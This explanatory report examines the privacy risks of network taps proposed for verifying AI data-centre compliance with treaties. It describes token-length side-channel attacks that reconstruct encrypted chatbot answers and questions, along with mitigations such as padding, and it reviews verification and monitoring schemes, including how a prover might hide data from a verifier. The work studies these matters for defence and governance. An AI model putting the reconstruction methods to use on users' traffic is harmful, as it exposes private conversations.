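# Privacy Risks of Network Monitoring Used to Verify AI Workloads

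## How chatbot traffic can reveal content despite encryption

Network monitoring is one of several methods that researchers have proposed for checking whether the operators of AI data centres follow agreed rules. The rules could come from a national law or an international treaty, and could, for example, require an operator to declare every large computation. The operator is called the *prover* because it has to show that its workloads comply. The *verifier*, such as a foreign government or an inspectorate, checks whether they do. To give the verifier something to check, researchers propose attaching *network taps*, which are devices that copy or measure traffic, to the data centre's cables.

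The network cables that a verifier monitors also carry chatbot conversations. Encryption protects the text of these conversations over most of the route, but experiments since 2024 have shown that the sizes and timings of encrypted messages reveal part of their content. The records a verifier keeps to check compliance might therefore expose what users wrote or read, even if the verifier never holds a decryption key.

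### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Portugal. The user's browser connects to the service using TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard encryption for web traffic. The browser and the service first agree on secret keys. TLS then splits the data they send into records of at most 16,384 bytes and encrypts each one. The network carries these records in packets, whose addresses stay unencrypted so that routers can deliver them.

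The question travels to the service as a single message. At the data centre, it passes through a router at the network's edge and reaches a gateway, which usually decrypts it. The internal network then carries the readable request to a server with AI chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe this route in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* because they want to put a monitoring device on it. They note that unencrypted traffic inside data centres is not unusual, though some operators also encrypt their internal links.

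The language model on that server generates its answer one *token* at a time, working out each from the question and the tokens before it. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. For example, "tokenize" may split into "token" and "ize" (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn et al., 2024, *What Was Your Prompt?*). The space before a word usually belongs to the word's token. Since a long answer takes a while to generate, most chatbots *stream* it, sending each piece to the user as soon as the model produces it. The pieces go back through the gateway, which encrypts them.

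When a chatbot streams its answer, an outside observer sees the question as one message of a certain size and the answer as a long run of small messages with gaps between them. Encryption hides the content but leaves *traffic metadata* visible, meaning packet sizes, times, directions and counts. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) represents a conversation as a list of triples (t, s, d), which give the time, size and direction of each packet. In the paper's measurements, the type of question affected the gaps between packets even when the model stayed the same, and different models answered the same question with different timing patterns.

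### What the size of a message gives away

Encryption scrambles data but barely changes how long they are. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, put the relation like this:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

The length of the ciphertext (the data after encryption) equals the length of the plaintext (the data before encryption) plus a constant, C. The current TLS standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), divides a record's length into the content, any filler the sender adds, one byte for the content type, and an expansion of at most 255 bytes that depends on the cipher. If the sender adds no filler, only the content's length varies in practice. Some older ciphers work in blocks of, for example, 16 bytes and round the size up, so the ciphertext's length gives only an approximate length for the plaintext. If the text is compressed before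 encryption, the relation no longer holds for the original text.

A real measurement makes this concrete. The internet company Cloudflare, which hosts AI models for its customers, asked one of them to "tell me something about portugal" and recorded the encrypted packets that came back. According to Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, a post of March 2024, the first packet had a length of 95 and carried the token "Port". The second had a length of 93 and carried "ug". Four letters from 95 leaves 91, and two letters from 93 leaves 91 again, so in this case C is 91. That figure covers the formatting around each token as well as the overhead of encryption. Now suppose the answer continues until it reads "Portugal is a southern European country", with "al" as the third token:

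| Token | Characters, with the leading space | Size an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Port | 4 | 95 |
| ug | 2 | 93 |
| al | 2 | 93 |
| is | 3 | 94 |
| a | 2 | 93 |
| southern | 9 | 100 |
| European | 9 | 100 |
| country | 8 | 99 |

Cloudflare measured the first two sizes, and the rest follow from the formula. Anyone who knows the constant can subtract it to get the token lengths, 4, 2, 2, 3, 2, 9, 9, 8. "Southern" and "European" look identical, as do "ug", "al" and "a". The ambiguity grows quickly as the text gets longer. For the sentence "She has a … and a …", with a four-letter noun in the first gap and a five-letter noun in the second, Weiss and colleagues count at least 880 candidates for one gap and 905 for the other, or nearly 800,000 grammatical sentences with the same lengths. Recovering the words from the lengths therefore takes much more inference, and experiments that try it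 succeed only part of the time.

An observer can work out the length of each streamed token even when formatting makes up most of the message. Cankaya and colleagues put the formatting around each token at about 200 bytes, many times the size of the token itself, but an observer can subtract it if its size is fixed. Some services that Weiss and colleagues examined resent the whole answer so far with every new token, which still revealed the new token's length as the growth from one message to the next. Sending several tokens in one message hides some detail, because only their combined length is visible.

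The table describes a service without protection, and several large services have since added some. Cloudflare began adding filler of random length to each streamed token. OpenAI's current developer documentation page *Streaming events* lists a similar filler field, included by default. Customers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network links between them and OpenAI, but a monitoring device on those links would make that trust harder to justify. Filler changes the sizes of messages but not the time between them.

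### Why this is not a flaw in the encryption

The Portugal example relies on a *side channel*, an unintended route by which a system reveals information, and doesn't require breaking a cipher or stealing a key. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) traces the idea to work on cryptographic hardware by Paul Kocher, who showed in 1996 that the time a device takes to perform an encryption operation can reveal the secret key. In 1999, he and colleagues showed that power consumption can reveal it too. In 2002, Andrew Hintz applied the idea to networks by identifying encrypted web pages from their traffic patterns.

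The designers of TLS knew about this problem but did not promise to prevent it. "TLS does not hide the length of the data it transmits", Rescorla writes in the introduction to the standard. Applications can pad any record with filler and decide when and how much to add, but Rescorla warns that robust defences against traffic analysis will probably slow a service down and increase its traffic. A user who sees the padlock in the browser may reasonably assume that TLS offers broader protection.

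Liu and colleagues go further and argue that an efficient system cannot avoid the leak. They prove a lower bound on it. Let X be the kind of content that a connection carries and Y what an observer records. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much Y reveals about X. Their result, with one letter changed to avoid a clash with the constant above, is

I(X;Y) ≥ (1 / (2 ln 2)) · (ρ(Δ − 2LD) / 2)²

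Δ is how much two kinds of content differ, on average, in some measurable feature of their traffic before encryption, such as typical message length. D is the upper limit on how much encryption and the network distort that traffic, L is how sensitive the feature is to distortion, and ρ is the share of the difference that remains in the observer's measurements. The theorem applies when Δ exceeds 2LD, in which case the leak cannot be zero.

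The "inevitability" in the paper's title holds only under this condition. A service that sends every token at once, without filler, distorts its traffic very little, so D is small and the theorem applies. Padding every message to the same size and sending at a constant rate distorts the traffic a great deal, and the theorem then no longer guarantees a leak. Nor does the theorem establish how large a leak is. A leak above zero may still be far too small to reveal anything useful about a conversation, and only experiments can settle that.

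### Who can watch, and from where

How much an observer learns depends heavily on where the observer sits.

Most published attacks on chatbot traffic assume an eavesdropper on the user's own connection. A 2025 Microsoft blog post on its researchers' work gives the examples of a state actor at the internet provider, someone on the local network, and someone connected to the same Wi-Fi router. Such an eavesdropper is a *passive observer*, who records encrypted traffic but cannot decrypt or change it. The observer sees the sizes, times and directions of packets, and normally also their addresses, which show that a particular household is exchanging data with a particular chatbot company.

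A tap at the data centre's edge is at the far end of the same route, where it copies *north–south* traffic, the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. If the tap is before the gateway, it copies ciphertext, so it records the same sort of metadata that the eavesdropper has, but for everyone whose requests go to that facility. The packets may also arrive under the company's own internal encryption instead of the user's original TLS connection, which may make it harder to tell one person's conversation from another's.

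On the other side of the gateway, a tap handles everyone's text in readable form, so no one needs a side channel to learn what it contains. Privacy there depends on what the tap passes on. Cankaya and colleagues place their device at this point, but it sends the verifier only *hashes*, short fingerprints that commit the prover to the data without disclosing them. The prover keeps the underlying data in case the verifier later asks for a check, which would take place in a separate, secure facility.

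Finally, a tap can sit between machines inside the data centre, on *east–west* traffic. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest tapping the network cards and switches that link AI servers to log random samples of all the data entering and leaving the AI chips. They think it would be very difficult to tap the links between individual chips, or between a chip and its memory. Much of the traffic between servers consists of tensors, the large arrays of numbers that a model computes with, but it can also include users' questions and the model's answers as numbers that stand for tokens. If the operator does not encrypt these links, a sample could contain those questions and answers in encoded form.

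### What eavesdropping experiments can show about a verifier

The experiments put the observer next to the user, while the verifier in these proposals would work from inside the data centre or from its end of the route.

For their benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues sent 60 questions, 100 times each, to ten models on their own server and recorded the traffic at the user's end of the connection. They assumed that the observer can already tell where each conversation begins and ends. They also assumed a "closed world", in which the observer knows the full list of possible models or question types and has labelled recordings of each to learn from. Both assumptions are sensible for comparing attacks under equal conditions. But on a link at the edge of a large data centre, many conversations run side by side, and an observer would first have to separate them. A good score in the benchmark does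 not show that anyone can do this.

Laboratory traffic is also cleaner than real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or, who looked for conversations about one sensitive topic among thousands of unrelated questions, caution that network noise and the variety of real use could make their method less accurate. They add that a determined attacker might do better than they did, for example by using more training data or several conversations from the same user.

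A verifier that receives only hashes has less information than an eavesdropper on café Wi-Fi, because a hash does not reveal the length of the original text, although the number and timing of hashes could still reveal a little. A verifier that stores full metadata at the edge has more information than the eavesdropper, because it has metadata on traffic from every user of the facility, possibly over years, and the prover's declarations of which models were running. Those declarations would bring the closed-world assumption closer to being true.

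The eavesdropper experiments apply most directly to a tap that sits before the gateway and records the sizes and times of traffic, though they leave open how to separate the conversations. They are much less relevant to a tap behind the gateway or between the servers, where the text itself can pass through the device and a user's privacy depends on what the device keeps and who can open the log.

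## What the verification proposals would record

The information a monitoring scheme can expose depends first on what it collects. The evidence on this consists of design documents, and most of the equipment and procedures they describe have not been built. These documents can show what a scheme would collect, from whom, and who would hold the records, but not whether the records would leak in practice, because that depends on things a design leaves open, such as how well an operator guards its archive.

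Five proposals from 2024 to 2026 would use data ranging from the billing records that cloud companies keep anyway to a complete copy of every request and answer that enters or leaves a data centre.

### What is in use today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI hardware on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud companies' billing and bandwidth records get the top rating because the companies already collect them. Counters inside AI chips, which would measure computation directly, need years more work. More generally, Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

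A top rating does not mean that any regulator uses the records to check what companies report. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). But when Ansari's survey appeared in April 2026, the EU, the US and the UK all relied on companies' self-reported figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

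Network taps for verification were further from use. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues were still estimating the cost of a demonstration device, which they put at a few months' work by a small team of engineers, plus fairly cheap parts. Both papers predate the second half of 2026, so they cannot show whether a government or company has started a trial since then.

### Billing records and bandwidth totals

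The first proposal needs no network tap. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) suggested that companies renting out AI chips should act for governments much as banks do when they keep records and check identities under money-laundering rules. Their case study was US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above a set amount of computation. Under the order, the government also began to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. A later order revoked it in January 2025, so the case study is out of date, but the paper's inventory of what cloud companies record is still useful.

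To enforce a rule like this, a regulator has to know how much computation a job used and whether it was *training*, which produces a model, or *inference*, which runs a finished model to answer requests. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably work out both from data they mostly have already. A provider knows its customer's name, address, payment details, IP addresses and access times. For billing, it logs which chips the customer rented and for how long. To keep the service running, it measures power use and how much data the machines exchange over the network, and some providers also log how busy each chip is. Providers typically cannot inspect or retain customers' code or data.

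The amount of computation follows from a simple product:

operations = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a job achieves. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak of Nvidia's H100 in low-precision arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the job performs about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU threshold. At 10%, it performs about 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold, and the customer gets the same bill. Real utilisation runs from below 1% to around 90%, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A verifier can therefore use a bill to rule out that a small customer crossed a threshold, but needs more detailed readings to establish that a large one did.

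Ansari reports that classifiers using power, network and chip-activity data have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Heim and colleagues expect that customers could do this, but that it would slow their work somewhat.

This monitoring is fairly mild for chatbot users, because the records include the chatbot company as a customer but not the people who use its service. Heim and colleagues describe the information as non-confidential, but warn in a footnote that collecting and analysing some kinds of metadata could expose details of a customer's data. The interval between readings probably matters a great deal. An hourly average of network use combines a huge number of answers, whereas very frequent readings from a lightly used machine might track a single answer.

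### A limit on traffic instead of a log

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a treaty that forbids training runs above an agreed size. One method they find promising restricts traffic and needs no record of it. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections, but its connection to everything outside would be too slow for it to join other groups in a large training run.

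This works because training needs far more traffic than inference. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging *gradients*, the numbers that determine how training adjusts the model's weights. A full set has one number for each weight, so for a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per number, one uncompressed set takes 140 gigabytes. Cankaya and colleagues assume about 200 bytes of formatting around each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 200 kilobytes. A connection could therefore carry about 700,000 such answers in the time it needs to send one set of gradients.

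The limit would be set on the networking equipment around each group of chips. Scher and Thiergart think operators could introduce it with minor changes to existing technology. They think the verifier would need physical access to the chips and continued monitoring, but no access to code. The verifier has to be sure that the connection is slow and that there is no other. It does not need to know what any message contained, how long it was or who sent it, so a limit like this protects users' privacy better than even billing records do.

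The limit has two weaknesses. Researchers keep finding ways to spread a training run over distant sites with less traffic between them, and Scher and Thiergart expect a state that broke a ban to use such methods. The limit also doesn't cover what a finished model does for its users. Many possible rules concern this, and a verifier checking them has to know about every copy of the model in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the model's weights inside one data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. A treaty about how people use AI would therefore bring monitoring much closer to their conversations than a treaty about training would.

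### Random samples from inside the data centre

The network taps in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would help verify a wider set of rules. One such rule would require developers to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities, and deal with any unmanageable risks, before deploying it on a large scale. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, the verifier would check that operators have truthfully declared what their chips computed and have not left out any large computation. The scheme covers only operations that use thousands of high-end chips for months.

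The network taps that Baker and colleagues propose would record content. Their random samples of traffic between servers would include *kernels*, the small programs that AI chips run. Computers secured by both sides would rerun some of these kernels and compare the logs with the operator's declarations. Baker and colleagues call that comparison an unsolved problem.

The proposals call for sampling mainly because of the volume of traffic. Storing everything that passes through a tap between servers would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. Sampling would also keep most conversations out of the log, but a random sample from machines that serve a chatbot could include part of a medical question as easily as part of a recipe.

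The taps are useful only if data pass between machines unencrypted or the operator shares the key, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge could weaken security. They suggest disclosing keys only to chips that the prover oversees, or leaving the chips' built-in protection switched off in normal operation. The second option would remove a safeguard for users' text. Baker and colleagues add that tap hardware could strengthen encryption between servers, so the net effect is uncertain.

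A *trusted cluster* would analyze the logs. In this small facility, the verifier would supply and run the computers, and the prover would control what information leaves. The cluster could output as little as a yes or a no, but Baker and colleagues warn that an output of a few kilobytes could already leak algorithms or small amounts of training or usage data. If a result is ambiguous, one response they suggest is to let the tests output more. After that, the two sides could let people inspect the declarations, starting with the prover's own employees and potentially ending with the verifier reading the prover's code. The pressure to disclose more would therefore be greatest during a dispute.

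Their scheme also affects users more directly, because the verifier checks that a declared model produced its declared answers by rerunning the model on a sample of the original questions, which someone must have kept. Baker and colleagues note that these questions may include people's medical data or a state's classified intelligence, and that merely storing them creates a risk of leaks and may conflict with data protection law. Some AI companies now let customers choose to have none of their data kept.

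Baker and colleagues list several ways to reduce the risk. Large customers could store their own data and produce them on request. Companies could delete records after a few days if nothing looks wrong. The verifier could pick a random sample of hashes, without seeing the text behind them, and the company would then keep only the data in that sample. The scheme could also exempt people who own small amounts of data and accept their word, but Baker and colleagues point out that such people might not notice if a smaller model than the declared one had answered them. They estimate that storing the data for a month adds about 0.01% to the cost of processing them, so in practice only a rule would limit how long companies keep people's questions.

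### Logs at the boundary

*Verification for International AI Governance* is a 2025 report from Oxford and partner institutions by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They want a verifier to be able to check any rule about the computations in a data centre, whether it concerns training or the answers a model gives. They think such rules can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious work.

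Harack and colleagues' main idea is a *digital perimeter*, a boundary that data cannot cross unnoticed. In its most extreme form, the data centre has no connection to the outside, which rules out an online chatbot. In another form, equipment at the boundary uses keys from both parties to encrypt everything that leaves, so neither can read it without the other. That suits a trained model awaiting inspection, but a chatbot's answer has to reach its user in readable form, and they say a system should not encrypt such answers this way.

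The form of monitoring that matters most for chatbot traffic uses networking equipment that keeps a full log of the traffic for the prover and sends the verifier a stream of hash commitments to that log. In principle, this equipment could sit between all the machines in a data centre. Harack and colleagues consider this impractical because of the quantity of data, and suggest placing it at the data centre's outer edge and around *pods*, groups of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together. Data leaving the building would then pass two checkpoints, and an operator would have to defeat both to hide something.

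If the verifier wanted to check a record, the prover would submit the data to a neutral data centre that both parties had inspected. Automated tests there would release only the result, and the facility would then verifiably delete the data. Harack and colleagues suggest that a domestic regulator could also use this method to show credibly that it could not expose people's private data, especially if civil society groups helped to inspect the facility.

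The report's cautions are mostly about how well the scheme would catch cheating. A verifier can inspect everything that crosses the boundary and still "you won't know its full meaning", because the prover could hide a message in digits that look like noise. The report therefore recommends adding other evidence, including readings of power use, heat or sound. It acknowledges that this creates a privacy risk, since measurements of a chip's power use taken 1,000 times a second can expose the data it is processing, even on a chip designed to keep those data secret. It proposes treating such readings as confidential and suggests that averages over longer periods do not carry the same danger. The same risk applies to any detailed sensor added to make verification more certain.

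### A full copy of requests and answers

Cankaya and colleagues would extend the boundary log to every link between a data centre and the outside world, using a device placed behind the gateway. They want to check that the data centre performs no undeclared computation. The device is meant to make it infeasible to get the results of a secret computation out through the monitored cables without leaving a trace, though it would not stop the computation from running.

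The proposals' working assumption is that the prover keeps the entire content of the monitored traffic, except for the technical details of each connection, which the monitoring device rewrites. For a chatbot, the records would include every question and every token of every answer. The prover would have to keep them for as long as the agreement required. If an operator encrypts traffic inside the data centre, it would store the keys with the records so that the records could be decrypted in a later check. A link of 100 gigabits a second, which is typical at the edge of a data centre, could carry more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) a day at full capacity.

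The verifier would examine only a sliver of this. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, it finds at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, a verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator that has falsified one record in a thousand, whether the archive holds a million records or a trillion. The operator has to keep every record because it cannot know in advance which ones the verifier will pick, so the archive poses a much greater privacy risk than the checks.

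Cankaya and colleagues require that the verifier must not be able to extract the prover's proprietary information. This would also protect users' conversations from the verifier, but not from whoever runs the data centre. If the chatbot company runs it, the company already sees the conversations, and the main change is that it must keep ones it might otherwise have deleted. If the chatbot company rents machines from a cloud company, the archive could give the cloud company text that, according to Heim and colleagues, such providers normally cannot inspect or retain. Baker and colleagues add that under an international agreement the prover could be a government. The archive might then make it easier for that government to read its own people's conversations, even if the treaty kept foreign inspectors from reading them.

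### What reaches the verifier

Under the five proposals, the verifier would receive coarse data, such as a total, or opaque data, such as a hash. None would routinely give the verifier a log of every packet's size and time, which is the kind of data that eavesdropping experiments rely on. A government that wanted a cheaper scheme could still choose to keep such a log at the edge of a data centre.

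The table shows what the verifier would receive in normal operation, before it asked for any closer check.

| Record | Who holds it | What the verifier receives directly |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity and billing data (Heim and colleagues) | Cloud company | Reports on customers or training runs that the rules cover |
| Power use, network use and chip activity (Heim and colleagues) | Cloud company | The company's estimate of the type and amount of computation |
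| None needed for individual messages (Scher and Thiergart) | Nobody | Evidence from physical monitoring that the connection stays slow |
| Random samples of traffic between servers or chips (Baker and colleagues) | The taps, then the trusted cluster | An agreed test result, at minimum a yes or a no |
| Questions and answers kept for rerunning (Baker and colleagues) | AI company or its customers | Nothing, or hashes from which to choose a sample |
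| Full log at the edge of a data centre or pod (Harack and colleagues) | Prover | Hash commitments |
| Full content of requests and answers (Cankaya and colleagues) | Prover | Hashes and their time of arrival |

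## Experiments that reconstruct text from packet sizes

Two research groups have tried to reconstruct text from packet sizes, which a government could log at the edge of a data centre. Weiss and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots that sent each token in a separate message. In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied services that had begun to group or pad their tokens, and tried to recover users' questions as well as the answers. Most research on chatbot traffic has a more modest aim. McDonald and Bar Or, for example, tried only to identify the topic.

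The high success rates that both groups reported mostly measure whether a guess was on the right subject. The share of text that anyone recovered word for word is much smaller.

### From token lengths to sentences

Hundreds of thousands of grammatical sentences can fit a list of token lengths like the one in the Portugal example, but a chatbot would be unlikely to write most of them. The 2024 approach was to use a language model to pick out the likely ones.

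Weiss and colleagues treated this as a translation task. They took T5, an existing language model that can translate between human languages, and trained it on sentences paired with the lengths of their tokens. The sentences came from a public collection of chatbot answers to general questions. The trained model could then propose a sentence to match a list of lengths it had not seen before. Existing models without this training succeeded only 0.07% of the time.

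The model worked through an answer in segments, each roughly a sentence long. From the second segment on, it looked for a text Rᵢ with a high value of

p(Rᵢ | Tᵢ, R̂ᵢ₋₁)

This is the probability of the text given the observed token lengths, Tᵢ, and the model's guess at the previous segment, R̂ᵢ₋₁. If the previous sentence explained how to apply an itch cream, the next may well explain how often to use it, so the context rules out many candidates. But mistakes carry over, because a wrong opening gives the model the wrong context for later segments.

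An observer also has no original text to check guesses against, as Cloudflare pointed out when it assessed the attack. The model's confidence in a guess gives some indication of its accuracy, but a fluent sentence with wrong details looks much like a correct one.

### Exact and approximate recovery

*Exact recovery* reproduces the original words, while *approximate recovery* produces a text that keeps some of the meaning in different words. The two can have very different consequences for the person whose conversation is recovered. Both studies report mainly approximate recovery.

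Weiss and colleagues scored each guess by *cosine similarity*. A separate model turned the original sentence and the guess into two lists of numbers, v and v̂, that represent their meanings. The score is then

φ = (v · v̂) / (‖v‖ ‖v̂‖)

The score can range from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. To find out what score counts as a loss of privacy, the researchers showed 50 pairs of sentences to 100 people and asked whether the guess revealed the content or topic of the original. Most people said yes when the score was above about 0.5, so the researchers counted every guess above 0.5 as a success.

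That is a reasonable test of whether a topic has leaked, but a loose test of whether the text itself has been recovered. A sentence about alcohol harming the liver was reconstructed as one about alcohol harming sleep, and the guess passed with a score of 0.66. Another sentence said that certain foods help with mental focus and productivity. The guess, which was about foods helping with weight loss and inflammation, passed at 0.53. In a longer example, advice to universities on affirmative action and access to leadership roles was reconstructed as advice to institutions on hiring policies and access to jobs, and the guess scored 0.80.

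The first guess would help someone find users who discuss alcohol, but someone who wants to know about a particular user's health would learn something false and might act on it. Approximate recovery can therefore harm people both by exposing what they discussed and by attributing to them things they never read or wrote.

### What the 2024 attack recovered

The main test used 10,000 answers that the model had not seen in training. Success fell as the researchers scored more of each answer:

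| Part of the answer | Right subject (φ above 0.5) | Very close (φ above 0.9) | Identical, character for character |
|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 53% | 27% | 13% |
| First five segments | 39% | 14% | 3% |
| Whole answer | 38% | 9% | 1% |

The attack accurately reconstructed 27% of first segments and got the topic right for 53%. For whole responses, it got the topic right 38% of the time and every character right about 1% of the time. The study's abstract mistakenly describes the first-segment figures as shares of an assistant's responses, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unauthorised AI tools on company computers, repeats them as if they applied to whole responses.

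The first segment alone can still reveal what a user asked about, because chatbots often restate the question in their opening sentence. The model perfectly recovered one such opening, which introduced a list of common symptoms of depression in young adults.

Weiss and colleagues also looked at how 15 AI assistants sent their answers and judged most of them vulnerable or possibly vulnerable. They then tried the attack on real encrypted traffic from four services, scoring only the first segment of each answer. The attack correctly identified the subject in 38% of cases for ChatGPT in a browser, 53% for the custom assistants in OpenAI's marketplace and 41% for Microsoft's Copilot. When the services were busy and sent some tokens together, the rates fell to 36%, 50% and 30%.

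The lowest rate, 18%, was for OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. The API sent tokens in pairs, so an observer saw only the combined length of each pair. Fewer than 1% of the openings from the API were reconstructed exactly, compared with 4% from ChatGPT in a browser and 10% from the marketplace.

Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples using their test materials. When its engineers tried other answers and other models, they found that the accuracy of the reconstructions "varied immensely". They still considered the risk serious enough to add protection immediately.

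### Why predictable phrasing helps

Chatbots often repeat themselves. At the time, an answer to a personal question often began by explaining that the writer was an AI language model without beliefs of its own. Requests for a recipe got "Certainly!" and a standard introduction. Lists have regular numbering and line breaks, which show in the token lengths. Refusals can also reveal the topic, because a chatbot that declines to help with a phishing email usually mentions phishing. Long names such as "Yellowstone National Park" were also often reconstructed correctly, whatever the rest of the sentence was about.

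The openings of answers were easier to recover than the middles because they contain more stock phrases. A stock phrase matches many lengths in the list at once, which leaves the model fewer words to infer.

Weiss and colleagues measured how much the attack depended on these habits by training a second copy of the model on ordinary web text instead of chatbot answers. This copy succeeded on 5% of first segments, compared with 53% for the copy trained on chatbot answers. The success rate of the chatbot-trained copy fell to 28% on topics missing from its training data. An observer therefore has to know how the target chatbot writes, and preferably what its users tend to ask about.

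Neither kind of knowledge is hard to get, because anyone can open an account and collect answers, and public collections exist. The researchers also argue that the method transfers between assistants, because their model did well against Copilot when trained only on GPT-4's answers. But Copilot ran on GPT-4 at the time, which weakens this evidence. A chatbot that writes differently would probably require new training.

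### After services grouped and padded their tokens

Weiss and colleagues warned the companies in February 2024, and within a month most had changed how they sent answers. OpenAI's API later began to vary the number of tokens in each message instead of always sending them in pairs. Changes like this broke the 2024 method because it needed a model trained for one particular way of sending tokens. *SkillWatermark* (2026), which describes a different way to infer private information from AI agents' traffic, treats the 2024 method as ineffective under current conditions.

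Zhang and colleagues examined how much information still leaked after the changes. They surveyed AI applications and sorted them into seven typical arrangements. They considered only the chatbots that large companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves to be fully protected. These chatbots combined grouping with filler, and an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. The other six arrangements still leaked one or both of two kinds of information.

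When a service groups several tokens into one message, an observer can still work out their total length in characters. If the service sends "Hello world" as two separate tokens, the observer can work out lengths of five and six (the second token includes the space). If it sends them together, the observer learns only the total of eleven, which many other pairs of words would also fit. Grouping therefore increases the number of possible texts, but the total length still limits them.

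The other was the number of tokens that arrive together. To run faster, some systems produce several tokens in one step when the text is easy to predict, so that number depends partly on the content.

Much of the remaining leakage came from applications that use another company's model. Suppose a medical website sends its users' questions to a large AI company's API. The AI company may pad the answers it sends to the website, but common web software then forwards them to users one token at a time, without padding. The website's developers may not know that this second connection also needs protection.

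Zhang and colleagues used example conversations instead of training a model to translate one fixed pattern of lengths. They sent each application thousands of questions, as an ordinary customer could, and recorded the conversations and their traffic. Their system, NetEcho, compared a target's traffic with these records and picked out conversations that had produced similar traffic. A language model then wrote a similar answer that fit the observed lengths, and another model guessed the question. The system repeated this a few times to improve its guesses.

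### What NetEcho recovered

The tests covered six applications: the chatbot and the API of the Chinese company DeepSeek, the API for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a chatbot built on a GPT model with standard web software, and two set-ups that the researchers ran themselves with an openly available model. In the medical conversations, artificial patients gave their symptoms and asked which disease on a list fitted best. The legal conversations used clauses from real contracts. The researchers tried to recover 100 conversations for each application in each field, 1,200 in all.

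They report recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation and succeeding in 95% of cases. The 70% does not mean that seven words in ten were right. It corresponds to an average of three similarity scores, for characters, words and meaning, and some of that similarity was there before the system reconstructed anything. Averaging the three scores over the six applications gives these results, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

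| Text | Earlier conversations with similar traffic | After reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Medical questions | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Legal answers | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Legal questions | 0.42 | 0.53 |

Reconstruction added almost nothing for the medical questions, because they all followed the same template and any other patient's question already looked very similar. The gain was much larger for the legal answers, which is good evidence that message sizes helped recover actual wording.

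The 95% success rate has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues averaged the results for the question and the answer and counted a similarity of 50% as a success, following the 2024 study. On the scores in the table, the earlier conversations alone averaged 0.69 in the medical set and 0.52 in the legal set. With such a low threshold, the success rate shows that the system could usually find the right kind of conversation, but not that it could reconstruct what was said.

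The character scores are a better measure of how much wording was recovered. When the GPT-based chatbot streamed single tokens, the reconstructed answers scored 0.85 for medicine and 0.86 for law. On the GPT-4o API, which mostly sent tokens in pairs, they scored 0.47 and 0.49. Reconstructed legal answers from the API were also slightly less similar in meaning to the originals than those from the earlier conversations (0.81 against 0.84). Pairing the tokens hid much of the wording, but the subject often remained visible.

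A larger legal test used 100 types of clause instead of ten, some far more common than others. By the same lenient standard, the system succeeded in at least 88% of cases. It did worse on the conversations least like those it had collected, where average similarity fell to about half. Longer answers were also harder because errors accumulated.

The cost is unlikely to put off a determined observer. Processing the 1,200 conversations in the main tests took about $55 in fees to AI companies and roughly 150 hours of computing on AI chips, not counting the computing needed to collect some of the examples.

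### Why questions are harder than answers

Unlike a streamed answer, a question travels as a single message, so its size shows only roughly how long it is. Weiss and colleagues did not try to reconstruct questions from their packets, but they noted that an observer could sometimes infer the question from the answer, or read it there if the chatbot repeated it.

Zhang and colleagues developed this into a method, but it is limited because many questions lead to much the same answer. The observer also can't learn one user's writing style as easily as a chatbot's, because anyone can collect as many samples as they want from the chatbot. In the legal set, reconstructed questions scored 0.53 and reconstructed answers scored 0.83. The medical questions scored higher than the medical answers only because of their template.

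This limit is some comfort to users, because people describe their own circumstances in the question. An answer about divorce law reveals that someone asked about divorce, but it may not reveal who is leaving whom or why.

Questions can also leak through the websites an AI agent visits. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied agents that visit 70 to 140 websites to answer a question. They report recovering over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts from only the addresses the agents visited and the times of the visits. This recovery is also approximate, and they scored it with their own similarity measure. The attack doesn't use packet sizes, so padding the chatbot's answer would not prevent it.

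### Which results still hold

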